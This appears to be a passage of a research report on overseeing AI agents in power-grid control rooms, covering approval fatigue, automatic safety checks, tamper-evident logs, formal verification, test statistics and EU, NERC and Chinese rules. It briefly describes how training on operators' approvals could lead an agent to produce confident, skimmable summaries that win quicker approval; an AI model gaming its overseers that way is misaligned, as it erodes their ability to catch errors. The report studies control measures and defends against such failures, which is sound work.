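Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make a stronger claim than Bainbridge did. In their August 2026 position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they review research on automation, medicine, programming and writing, and argue that overseeing AI agents itself damages the abilities that oversight requires. An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and keeps asking for approval. The user stops paying close attention, which they call approval fatigue. The user also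 practises the underlying task less and becomes worse at judging the agent's work.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, a tired user's approval counts as a success just as a careful user's does. Training can then favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which encourage even quicker approval.

The loop would be a greater danger for a language-model agent that learned from operators' approvals than for an agent trained in a simulated grid. The simulation-trained agent's reward depends on the simulated result, not on whether an operator was paying attention. For the language-model agent, the risk would be greatest in how it explains its proposals. A grid company can weaken the loop by later checking approved actions against what happened on the grid.

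Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts over many steps while the person tries to keep up. The second is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but point out that reading explanations requires attention that has already faded, and that explanations can increase unjustified trust. The third is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this and that current rules require oversight anyway.

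The evidence does not settle how far this applies to control rooms. Much of it comes from programmers, chatbot users and people writing essays, and some is self-reported. Operators are certified, train for emergencies and work in shifts, so they already have some of the protections the paper recommends. The survey's findings on experts also suggest that automation bias is weaker among people doing their own job. But those findings come from studies of particular tasks, whereas the worry is about the effect of spending years approving proposals that are nearly always right. A study that followed operators for several years, and regularly tested them without the AI, would show whether their training and expertise outweigh that effect.

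### Remedies and the evidence for them

**Reviewing only exceptions** saves the most time. Suppose software picks out 500 of the 10,000 proposals as unusual, and these include 8 of the 10 wrong ones. Reviewing them takes 17 hours instead of 333. If the operator, with more time and more reason to be suspicious, catches 90% of the errors among them, he or she stops about 7 and blocks only about 5 good actions. But if the software picks out only 5 of the wrong proposals, the operator stops 4 or 5, which is worse than reviewing everything.

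Having a person review only some of the AI's proposals saves time, but any gain in safety depends entirely on which proposals are selected. The AI's confidence is a poor basis for selecting them because it can stay high in unfamiliar conditions. Fixed criteria are safer. For example, a person could review every proposal that disconnects customers or involves a line with doubtful measurements. The remaining proposals run without approval, so they need automatic checks.

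**Independent displays** give the operator information that does not come through the AI. The case for them is strong because an operator who sees only the AI's version of the grid cannot discover that it is wrong. A display that uses the same faulty grid model as the AI would not reveal the error. In the example of the city, the useful display is the raw reading of zero on the second line. But independent information helps only if operators believe it, and FirstEnergy's operators did not believe it in 2003.

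**Regular manual operation** follows directly from Bainbridge's argument. Researchers have studied two versions in laboratory control tasks. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored leaving part of the task to the person as a way to keep people involved. In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, Kaber and Endsley (2004) examined alternating control between the person and the machine as a way to manage workload. These tasks are much simpler than running a grid and provide little evidence about skills that fade over years.

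A grid company would probably choose quiet days for manual operation because mistakes do less damage then. Operators would keep up their routine skills but get no practice with the rare events where they are needed most.

**Simulator drills** can fill that gap, and this is the best-established remedy. Each of NERC's four operator certificates already requires 30 hours of simulation training, according to Bose, Podmore and Spanel (2023), which can include emergency drills and restoration after a blackout. Companies could add cases in which the AI is wrong. PNNL's new 12-hour course in critical thinking comes close to this. It tests operators before the lessons and again in a final exercise, and records which displays they open after an event. One score is

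A = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of recommended steps the operator took, FP the number of unnecessary steps taken, and FN the number of recommended steps missed. An operator who takes three of four recommended steps and one unnecessary step scores 3/5, or 60%. Fallon also describes training in which operators study cases that an AI misclassified, to learn what its errors look like. The course can show whether operators improve in the simulator, but only later tests can show whether the improvement lasts.

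Drills alone do not show how carefully operators review proposals during routine work. To measure this, Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the real proposals. If a company planted 100 errors among 10,000 proposals and an operator caught 60, the operator's true detection rate would probably be between 50% and 70%. The software would have to block every planted action, even if the operator approved it. Planted errors would also give operators a reason to stay alert, because they would see two or three per shift, compared with one real error every four shifts. However, planted errors take up operators' time and may make them distrust a good system.

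Another suggestion in the paper is to have operators record their own decision before they see the AI's, which prevents the AI's answer from influencing theirs. This is too slow to do for every proposal, because the PNNL participant needed about eight minutes on average to solve a problem alone for the first time. A company could still require it for a small sample of proposals or for the most serious actions.

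**Limits on workload** have some support from a related industry. Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, reports an experiment in which better-organised alarms and automated help improved operators' performance in simulated plant emergencies, although one measure, the amount of gas flared, was about the same under two of the alarm designs. Breaks and task rotation are commonly recommended to reduce fatigue, but the operators in PNNL's training sessions said that changing stations made alarms harder to manage.

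A company could limit each operator to reviewing, say, ten proposals an hour, which at two minutes each would leave 40 minutes for other work. But during a storm the AI may produce dozens while the phones are ringing, so the company needs either a second person it can call in or a decision made in advance about which proposals can wait and which may proceed without review.

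## Limits, checks and tests before an AI may act

When a proposal goes ahead without an operator's review, software has to check it instead. Software can check the 10,000th proposal as thoroughly as the first, which people rarely manage once nearly every proposal turns out to be right. But it catches only the kinds of error its developers planned for.

The city with two lines shows how the checks work. At a load of 120 MW, the first line carries 80 MW and the second 40 MW, which breaks the N-1 rule. The AI proposes to switch on a third line with the same impedance and limit as the second. The three lines would then carry 60, 30 and 30 MW, and losing the first would leave 60 MW on each of the other two.

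### Checks before the command

The first check compares the proposal with a list of permitted actions. *TwinGridShield* (2026) describes a language-model agent that can only fill in fixed command forms, for example by naming a switch and specifying whether to open or close it. The agent cannot access the equipment directly, so every command must pass through separate monitoring software. In *Grid-Orch* (2026), a language model can use a grid simulator only through 36 defined tools and cannot run its own code. Picault and Goubet also propose matching the tools to the user's role, so that an agent in the control room could not alter the structure of the grid model as planners do.

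For the city, the list might let the AI switch the third line but not disconnect customers. Such a list stops invented commands and commands to equipment outside the AI's remit, but not a permitted action at the wrong moment. *OperAItor* (2026), a study of AI agents in simulated chemical plants, points out that a command can address a real controller and stay within its range, yet still bring an emergency shutdown closer. A list so strict that the agent can do nothing also prevents it from helping the plant recover. No list helps if the AI can reach the equipment by a second route, and *TwinGridShield* assumes that it cannot.

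The next test is of data quality. Software checks that the measurements are recent, that neighbouring meters agree and that the recorded switch positions fit the flows. If the grid model shows the second line in service but its meter reads zero, the software blocks the proposal. These checks can still miss false readings that agree with each other and facts that no meter records. For example, a meter reads zero both on an idle line and on one that a crew has grounded for repair. Switching on the grounded line would cause a short circuit and could kill someone, so the software also has to check the crews' work permits, which may be out of date.

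The third check is whether current conditions lie within the range on which the developers trained the AI. Al-Refai and colleagues take the idea from ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles. Under the standard, the developer defines the conditions the system can handle, detects when it has left them and triggers a safe fallback. If the developers trained the city's AI on loads of 40 to 130 MW, the check would stop the proposal at a load of 150 MW.

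An unusual combination of readings is harder to detect than a single reading outside its range. Suppose one line always carried twice as much power as another in the training data. If both now carry 40 MW, each reading is within its own range, but the two never occurred together, so something about the grid must have changed. A better check measures how far the whole set of readings is from the nearest training cases. The developers then have to set a limit on that distance. A tight limit stops the AI in many situations it would have handled well, while a loose one lets it act in storms even though it has seen very few examples of them.

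The fourth check applies the action to a copy of the current grid state and runs a conventional power flow, first with all lines in service and then with each line removed in turn. It also confirms, as Rojas and colleagues recommend, that the solver found a solution. The third line passes because losing any one line would not put more than 80 MW on any remaining line.

However, the simulation repeats any errors in its grid model. If someone entered the third line's limit as 100 MW when it is really 50, the check would approve the action, although losing the first line would overload the third by 10 MW. The AI, the check and the operator's screen would all have the same wrong limit, and no measurement would reveal the error. *TwinGridShield* also uses a simplified power flow that leaves out voltage, so it could not have detected a problem like Spain's.

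Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a check that simulates each of an AI agent's actions one step ahead and replaces any that would overload a line with a cautious alternative. On a 14-substation test grid, in runs of at most 200 steps, the agent lasted 164 steps on average without the check and 188 with it. The check could not make up for the lack of a fairly good agent, since runs with randomly chosen actions lasted only 102 steps even with the check in place.

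An average of 188 means that some of the protected runs also ended early, although Malik presents the check as a hard guarantee. An action can be harmless in the next step and still leave the grid with no good option a few steps later. The check also did not test what would happen if another line failed. When Malik forced a line out of service, the unprotected agent failed within 50 steps on average. The check helped, but it rejected many actions. A grid company could treat a sudden rise in rejections as a warning that the AI may no longer suit the grid.

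Some designs return a rejected plan to the AI to revise. In *From Detection to Action* (2026), a language model receives the reasons for the rejection and changes its plan. This can fix a small fault in a good plan, but it also gives the check more chances to pass a bad one by mistake. If the check wrongly passes 1% of bad plans and the AI submits 20 different bad plans, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The company should limit the number of attempts.

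Adding checks helps less than it seems to, because the checks can share the same errors. If four checks each miss a tenth of the wrong proposals, and their misses are unrelated, only 1 wrong proposal in 10,000 passes all four. But if 2% of the wrong proposals result from an error in the grid model that all four checks use, all four miss them, and at least 200 in 10,000 pass. Published tests may overstate the protection, since *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) notes that none of the earlier studies it reviews corrupted the data that both the agent and its check relied on. Checking proposals against a separately maintained list of line limits would add more safety than a fifth check that uses the same grid model.

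### Execution, log and fallback

The grid can change between the check and the command. A minute after the simulation, an operator might give a crew permission to work on the third line. The release should therefore expire quickly, and the software should check the permits and switch positions again just before it acts. Many SCADA systems also select the switch first and wait for the substation to confirm which one it is before ordering it to move. Relays and local interlocks stay active whatever the result of the earlier checks, as the plant's own protection does in *OperAItor*. These measures stop outdated and misdirected commands, but they do not catch a switch recorded under the wrong name.

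After the command, the measurements should match the forecast. The third line's flow should rise from zero to about 30 MW, and the first line's should fall from 80 to 60 MW. If the switch shows as closed but the flow stays at zero, the other end of the line may be open, and the AI must not choose its next action as if the line were working. The effect on voltage takes longer to appear because transformers adjust with a delay. These measurements won't reveal a wrong line limit, because the limit only matters once the first line fails.

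The log cannot stop an action, but without it nobody can find out why one went wrong. For the third line, it should contain the measurements, the versions of the grid model and the AI, the result of each check, the command and the response. A copy of the AI alone is not enough to repeat the decision, because an AI system's behaviour also depends on data, configurations and policies, and models can give different results from one run to the next (Dvorackova, 2026, *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack*). RTE's software partly solves this with a tool that writes out a study as an ordinary program, which an engineer can rerun without the AI.

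Al-Refai and colleagues also call for tamper-evident logs. One common method gives each entry a short fingerprint calculated from its own text and the previous fingerprint:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

H is a function whose output, the fingerprint, changes completely if even one character of the input changes. If someone alters entry 500, its fingerprint and all the later ones no longer match. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate those fingerprints, so the company should regularly deposit the latest one with an outside party.

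Investigators can misread even a complete log if they treat the AI's explanation of an action as its cause. The recorded inputs and tool calls are better evidence. The company also has to hold these records itself because, according to Piernot in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, the organisation that has to explain a decision often lacks the evidence. Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* that New York regulators are auditing how utilities use AI.

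If an action goes wrong, the simplest response is to reverse it. Switching the third line off again takes seconds, but it restores the original breach of the N-1 rule, so someone still has to arrange redispatch. Other actions are harder to undo, such as stopping a power plant that needs hours to restart. A company can use this difference to decide which actions to automate first.

The AI may also fail to find any safe action. In *From Detection to Action*, control passes to the plant's safety system once a time limit runs out. On a grid, the fallback could be a fixed rule, such as a prepared redispatch, together with an alarm for the operator. Simply stopping is not always safe, because an overloaded line can fail if its load is not reduced. The fallback also needs its own software and data, which FirstEnergy's backup server did not have in 2003. An operator who serves as the fallback needs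 regular practice without the AI.

### What formal verification can prove

All these checks deal with one proposal at a time. Formal verification aims to prove something about a neural network in advance, for every input in a given range. If f is the network, X the set of inputs and F the set of outputs that respect the limits, the statement to prove is

f(x) ∈ F for every x in X

Ordinary tests cannot establish this, because even a narrow range of loads contains infinitely many cases.

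A toy network shows how the proof works. It has two neurons, each of which outputs zero when its input is negative, and it estimates the flow y on a line from the city's load x, both in megawatts:

y = 60 + max(0, x − 80) + max(0, 90 − x)

Suppose the line's limit is 100 MW and the load can be anywhere from 60 to 100 MW. The verifier, the program that searches for the proof, first calculates the most that each neuron can contribute, which is 20 for the first and 30 for the second, so y is at most 110. That bound is too high to prove that y stays within the limit, but it doesn't show a violation either, because the two neurons reach their maximums at different loads. The verifier then splits the range at 80 MW. Below 80 MW, the first neuron contributes nothing and the second at most 30. Above it, the first contributes at most 20 and the second at most 10. In both halves y is at most 90, which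 completes the proof.

Each split can double the number of cases, so large networks soon require too much computation to verify. In *Rethinking Neural Width for Alternating Current Optimal Power Flow Proxies*, Khandelwal, Basistha and colleagues (2026) list published networks with layers of up to 1,024 neurons for the same 118-node grid. Their own network has two layers of 50 neurons. It came within 0.05% of the lowest possible cost, compared with 0.55% for a network with 472 neurons per layer. They argue that such small networks are much easier to verify, though they report no proof.

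Work from the Technical University of Denmark covers the largest grids so far. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) trained networks to calculate the voltages of the cheapest dispatch, then looked for the worst violation that any combination of loads between 60% and 100% of nominal could produce. For some of the networks, they also ran a quick version of the verifier during training and penalised the violations it could not rule out. The table gives violations of the voltage limits as a percentage of nominal voltage.

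| Nodes | Worst in 5,000 test cases, with penalty | Proved upper bound, with penalty | Proved upper bound, without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0% | 13% | 344% |
| 118 | 2% | 38% | 132% |
| 300 | 8% | 37% | 273% |
| 793 | 5% | 35% | 5,300% |

The real worst case of the penalised networks lies between the first two columns of percentages. The tests may have missed it, and the proof may overestimate it because the verifier works with approximations and a time limit. A bound of 5,300% reflects the approximations more than the network. The penalty brings a large improvement, but a network that might be wrong by 35% of nominal voltage isn't fit to run a grid unchecked. Giraud and colleagues accept that the figure might need to fall further. They proved that the network for the 57-node grid never breaks a line limit. However, the penalty also made the answers less accurate. On the 793-node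 grid, the average error in the active power at a single load rose from about 10% to 15%.

In *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026), Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues at Vanderbilt University studied graph neural networks whose structure follows the lines of the grid. They took individual cases on grids of 24, 39 and 118 nodes and varied the power at each node. On the 118-node grid, they proved that 91.5% of the predicted voltages stayed within limits when the power varied by up to 0.1%, and 76.8% when it varied by up to 1%. The remaining voltages either broke a limit or could not be proved safe or unsafe. Uncertainty of 1% in the line data hardly changed the result.

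For a city that draws 120 MW, a variation of 1% covers only loads from 118.8 to 121.2 MW, and a passing cloud can change a solar plant's output by far more than 1%. The proof also assumes a fixed set of lines, so it does not cover the loss of a line, which is the case the N-1 rule addresses. The 118-node grid has 186 lines and transformers. One case took 17 seconds to prove, so separate proofs for all 186 single outages would take about 53 minutes. A conventional program that takes 10 milliseconds per outage would calculate all the outages in about two seconds.

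More fundamentally, these proofs are about the network's answers, not the grid. A network that always gave nominal voltage, whatever the input, would pass the voltage test. Tumlin and colleagues also verified a network that predicts whether a fault will set off a cascade. They proved that its answer would not change under variations of up to 1% in 93 of 100 cases, but the network was right only 81% of the time, so an answer can be proven stable and still be wrong.

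*Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (2025) avoids this problem by using a simplified power-flow model to calculate guaranteed bounds for the dispatch problem itself instead of for a trained network. Those bounds could serve as an independent standard for comparing an AI's plans.

None of these proofs covers an agent that makes a sequence of switching decisions, let alone a language model, which is vastly larger than the biggest network here. For the third line, an exact calculation of the one case gives better protection than verification. Verification is more useful for fast automatic control, where there is no time to simulate each action first.

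### Evidence for removing approval

The better the automatic checks, the less an operator's approval adds. In the earlier example of 10,000 proposals, review was worthwhile if a wrong action did more than about 17 times as much harm as blocking a good one. Suppose automatic checks now stop 8 of the 10 errors before the operator sees them. If the operator still catches 60% of the rest, review stops an average of 1.2 errors while still blocking about 100 good actions, so a wrong action must do more than about 83 times as much harm for review to be worthwhile. Approval may no longer be worthwhile for switching the third line on a quiet day, but it probably still is for disconnecting a hospital. A grid company should therefore decide separately for each kind of action whether to require approval, and it has four ways of collecting evidence.

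The cheapest test is to give the AI recorded measurements from past events and examine its choices. This works well for a first decision, but once the AI chooses differently from the operator, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next, and the company needs a simulator. The AI may also have been trained on the same events. A language model's training data very likely included accounts of the 2003 blackout, so a good result on a replay of it would prove little.

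Trials in a simulator allow a direct comparison with operators, including in emergencies. They need more events than most of the studies so far have used. Suppose operators fail in 20% of dangerous events and the AI in 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% level of significance, each side needs about

n = 7.84 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 196 events

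At half an hour each, that is about 98 hours of operators' time, which a large grid company can spare. The result applies to the real grid only as far as the simulator resembles it, and the usual simulators leave out much of what makes a shift difficult. RTE plans to test its language-model agents' tools alone, then the agents, and finally the work of staff who use the agents. This order makes it easier to find which part caused a failure.

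An AI can also run alongside the operators without authority to act. It receives live data and records what it would have done, while they run the grid. Of the methods that put no customer at risk, this is the only one that exposes the AI to new faults in real data, such as frozen meters and late switch reports. But only the operators' actions take effect, so nobody sees what the AI's plans would have led to. Disagreements are also hard to score. If the AI would have switched on the third line and the operator chose redispatch, both may have been right. Agreement doesn't prove the AI right either, because both may have relied on the same wrong line limit.

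The company must let the AI act on the live grid to learn how the grid responds to it. The company can start with actions that are easy to reverse, such as switching one reactor or the city's third line, in one area and with an operator watching. It can then add larger actions, busier hours and finally hours when nobody watches. Each stage needs a rule, set in advance, for withdrawing authority. For example, if an action causes a limit violation, the AI could need approval for that kind of action until engineers have found the cause. The weakness of this method is that success with the easy early actions, even a year of flawless reactor switching, is no evidence that the AI can choose which customers to cut off.

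### How many clean decisions are enough

Suppose an AI fails with probability p in each decision, and the decisions are independent. The chance of no failures in n decisions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one at which such a record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If an AI makes n decisions without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The company therefore needs about 30,000 decisions without a failure to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. At 50 decisions a day, that takes 600 days, and an AI with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would still fail about once every 200 days. If one failure occurs during the test, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the company needs about 47,000 decisions in total with no second failure.

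The decisions also have to be independent, and 50 decisions made on one hot afternoon are not. If each group of 50 depends on the same weather and grid layout, the 30,000 decisions are closer to 600 independent trials, and the bound rises to 3/600, or 0.5%.

Major emergencies are too rare for this approach. To show that an AI fails in fewer than 1% of them, a company needs about 300 without a failure. At five a year, that takes 60 years. The 600 days of routine success would include only about eight. Even if the AI handled all eight correctly, its failure rate in emergencies could still be as high as 31% (the exact formula gives less than 3/n when n is this small). Twenty grid companies could reach 300 emergencies in three years by pooling their records, but only if they all used the same AI on similar grids.

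The remaining option is a simulator, which can run 300 half-hour emergencies in less than a week and include failures that no grid company has yet had. But a perfect result applies only to the kinds of emergency in the simulator. If 2% of real emergencies have a cause that the simulator leaves out, and the AI fails in all of them, its real failure rate could be about 3% even after a perfect test. Replay and live data help because each real event that the simulator fails to reproduce shows developers what to add.

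All this evidence applies to only one version of the AI. An updated version might avoid the old one's mistakes but make new ones in situations the old one handled well. A change to the grid model or to a language model's instructions can have the same effect. At 50 decisions a day, a company that updates its AI every six months collects only about 9,000 decisions per version, so it can never show an error rate below about 1 in 3,000 from live records alone. If the model runs on a supplier's computers, the contract should rule out changes without notice.

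The old evidence still has some value after an update, because the company can replay all 30,000 past decisions with the new version. If it makes the same choice in 29,700 of them, engineers can concentrate on the 300 that differ. They still won't know how the new version behaves in situations outside those 30,000, so a cautious company would return it to human approval, or at least to running without authority, for a while.

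### Average and consistent performance

A high average score can also hide unreliable behaviour in any one situation. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged only 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and variants, even though they nearly always had the ability to answer. The best of them reached 92%.

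These percentages do not apply to a control room. The researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and most of the errors came from reading images. According to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, the models also made significant progress on the test within six months. The distinction still matters for grids, because a night shift can require the right decision many times in a row.

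Suppose two AIs each make the right decision 97% of the time. The first makes its errors at random, so its chance of getting ten decisions in a row right is 0.97¹⁰, or 74%. The second is always wrong in the same 3% of situations and right in all others. The second AI is much easier to make safe, because the company can find those situations and leave them to the operators.

A test that presents each event once gives both AIs the same score. If the company repeats each event 20 times, the first AI fails at least once in about 46% of the events and the second in 3%. The repetitions should differ slightly, with the city's load at 119, 120 or 121 MW, a little noise on the meters or a differently worded outage request. These variations matter even for an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which usually makes the same choice when the input is identical but may choose differently when one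 reading changes by 1 MW.

Repeated runs of the same emergency do not count as new events in the 3/n rule. If an AI passes 100 different emergencies 20 times each, that makes 2,000 successful runs, but n is still 100, so the upper bound on the share of emergencies it cannot handle reliably is 3%.

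## Legal duties and responsibility for AI decisions

Even if tests show that an AI can act safely without approval, the law may not allow it. A law can require a person to make the decision, require only that a person be able to intervene, or let the machine decide and hold someone responsible for the result. The European Union (EU), North America and China have different rules on this, but none of them bans automatic control of a grid outright, since all have used it for decades.

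### Which grid AI the EU treats as high-risk

Most duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to high-risk systems. In electricity supply, these are AI systems intended as safety components in running the network. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page says these systems are high-risk because their failure could endanger lives and disrupt social and economic activity.

The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), rewrote the definition in July 2026. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for non-safety aspects of optimisation, efficiency, automation or convenience does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

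In the city with two lines, an AI that redispatches power plants to meet the N-1 rule probably qualifies, because its purpose is to prevent a blackout. An AI that shuts down the expensive local plant to save money is harder to classify, because its purpose is economic but a mistake could leave the city dependent on one line. If separate software blocks every unsafe dispatch, the grid company can argue more strongly that an AI failure would endanger nobody.

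The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 take a similar approach. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), they treat AI as high-risk if it looks for anomalies in grid data to monitor load distribution or stability, but not if it forecasts demand to optimise the grid and other systems handle the core safety functions. To count as high-risk, the AI must also be used by a "critical entity", a formal status under another EU law, so the same software could be high-risk at a national transmission company but not at a small town's distribution company.

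*EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a trade-press article from E & M powernews, describes AI for switching and grid stability as high-risk under the EU AI Act. That interpretation is plausible for most of an operator's work, but it is not settled, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

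According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, classification under the draft guidelines depends only on a system's intended purpose, so keeping an operator in charge does not change it. An advisory tool can be high-risk even if operators make every decision, while a cost optimiser that acts by itself may not be.

The original Act also describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function, a description that fits a fire alarm. An AI that had taken over dispatch would arguably be necessary, so a company might claim that the Act does not cover it. It would be odd to regulate an AI that warns the operator but exempt one that replaces the operator, and the new definition makes the claim harder to defend because it emphasizes the consequences of failure.

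### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Systems already in service on that date stay exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption covers a type and model, so a supplier that lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical ones afterwards.

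This gives grid companies a reason to install an AI early and then leave it unchanged. But a grid gains new lines and solar plants every year, and an AI that nobody retrains will gradually stop matching it. It is unclear whether retraining the same neural network on new data would count as a significant change in design. If it does, the exemption rewards companies for running outdated models. If not, a company could repeatedly change its AI's behaviour through retraining without the system ever coming under the rules.

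Companies must already support their staff in learning about AI, although since the Omnibus they do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. EU grid rules also require transmission companies to train and certify the employees who run the grid in real time.

### Whether Article 14 forbids automatic operation

Article 14 of the Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The table lists what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and what each ability would require in a control room.

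| Ability that Article 14 requires | What it takes on a grid |
|---|---|
| Understand the AI's limits and notice malfunctions | Training on its typical errors, and measurements that do not pass through the AI |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Drills in which the AI is wrong |
| Interpret its output correctly | Substation names that operators use, not node numbers |
| Decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output | Actions that someone can undo, unlike stopping a plant that needs hours to restart |
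| Interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state | A fallback, because a line stays overloaded when the AI stops |

Article 14 does not list human approval of each action among its requirements. Where lawmakers wanted a person to confirm a result, they said so explicitly. The article generally forbids anyone to act on a remote biometric identification, such as a face match, until at least two competent people have separately verified it. It has no such rule for electricity, so it permits supervised automatic operation as long as the operator can really follow what the AI does and stop it.

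Unsupervised automatic operation is more doubtful. An alarm and an engineer on call might be proportionate oversight for an AI that only switches one reactor, but it would be hard to argue that they are enough for an AI that can disconnect customers.

In a collapse as fast as Spain's, an operator could press a stop button but would not have time to judge whether to press it. A strict court might decide that such oversight is not effective, while a more lenient one might accept limits that people set beforehand and a review afterwards. The lenient reading makes more sense for very fast actions, because the strict one would forbid an AI to act when a person is least able to help.

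*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act's oversight rules suit autonomous agents poorly. Lawmakers assumed that a system has clear boundaries and fairly stable risks once it is in use, whereas an agent plans, uses tools and adapts over long sequences of actions. A grid agent that can send only a few fixed commands is closer to the kind of system lawmakers had in mind. The criticism applies more strongly to a language-model agent that chooses which tools to use and which studies to run.

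### What falls on the grid company

A company that uses a high-risk AI system must follow the supplier's instructions. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* states, and Article 26 also requires that these people have training, authority and support. The company must monitor the AI, suspend it if it becomes dangerous, keep its logs for at least six months and inform workers before introducing it. A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure must be reported within two days. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

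Unlike many other providers of public services, grid companies do not have to assess effects on fundamental rights. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists critical infrastructure as an exception to this duty.

Companies that build their own AI, as RTE does, would also take on the supplier's duties if the system is high-risk. These include managing risks throughout the system's life and, according to the official text from the Council of the EU, planning for misuse that results from predictable human behaviour. Approving proposals out of habit is arguably such behaviour, so a supplier could not simply tell operators to check every proposal and assume that they will.

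A grid company can also become the legal supplier by changing what a purchased system is for, for example by letting a language-model agent bought for planning studies send switching commands. Under the Omnibus, the original supplier must then provide documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it clearly prohibited turning the product into a high-risk system. A software firm can easily add this prohibition to its terms, and the grid company would then have to find the agent's weaknesses itself. In *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), DLA Piper therefore expects contracts to settle who handles testing, logs, updates and help after an incident.

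### Certified operators in North America

NERC's reliability standards are mandatory for the transmission grid in the United States and most of Canada. In the United States, a violation can cost a company more than $1 million a day.

Standard PER-003 requires reliability coordinators, balancing authorities and transmission companies to staff real-time operating positions with holders of a NERC certificate. NERC's glossary defines a system operator as an individual at a control centre who operates the grid or directs its operation, so an AI cannot fill the position. But the standard does not set a minimum number of people per shift, so a company could go from three desks to one and still comply if the remaining operator can do the work.

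Other standards cover the authority to act. TOP-001 requires a transmission company to keep its area reliable through its own actions or by issuing operating instructions. Power plants must obey these instructions unless, for example, doing so would be unsafe. The glossary defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel. If an AI orders a plant to cut its output by 20 MW without an operator's involvement, the plant's owner could argue that the duty to obey does not apply. EOP-011 requires emergency plans to provide for manual load shedding under an operator's control.

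These rules still allow some decisions to be made automatically, as in automatic generation control and automatic load shedding. Automatic operation therefore seems lawful if a certified operator is on shift to supervise it, but leaving a transmission control room empty does not.

NERC's white paper on AI in real-time operations goes further than the standards and advises that operators have the final input. If an AI redispatched two plants while a certified operator watched, the company would be ignoring that advice but not necessarily breaking a standard. Ignoring the advice carries no penalty.

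Grid companies that use AI also have to comply with NERC's cybersecurity standards. *AI in the Control Room*, from the training vendor HSI, points out that NERC did not write these standards for self-learning or frequently updated systems, so companies have to decide who certifies a model and how to track its updates. HSI sells services to these companies, but the gap it describes is real. A rule about documenting software changes, for example, is harder to apply to a model that adjusts itself every night than to a new program version.

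### New York's audit

Federal reliability standards do not cover local distribution grids, which states mostly regulate. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their AI policies within 60 days. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, the commission will compare those policies with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI. It is concerned about invented answers, configuration errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", among other risks to critical infrastructure.

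The order covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it applies to demand forecasts as well as to agents that open switches. Con Edison, which supplies New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and the early detection of equipment problems, but did not mention control-room decisions.

The audit does not require a person to make or review any decision. Its value will depend on how much detail the commission demands. An entry such as "AI for outage management" could describe a program that estimates repair times or one that reconnects customers, and only the second needs strict limits. A list that named the AI's operating mode and the equipment it can control would give regulators details missing from the public accounts from China.

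### Policy and practice in China

China's 1993 regulation on grid dispatch requires dispatchers on duty to hold a certificate. It also forbids anyone to operate equipment under a dispatch centre's control without the duty dispatcher's permission. A dispatcher could presumably give that permission in advance for a class of actions. The agent in Xinchang may have had such permission when it stopped hydropower units in June 2026, but the public account does not explain its authority.

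Newer policy promotes AI. 经济参考报 reports that four government bodies, including the National Energy Administration and the country's main planning agency, issued the 2026 action plan to expand the energy sector's use of AI by 2030. The plan also calls for a much better supply of clean energy to AI computing centres.

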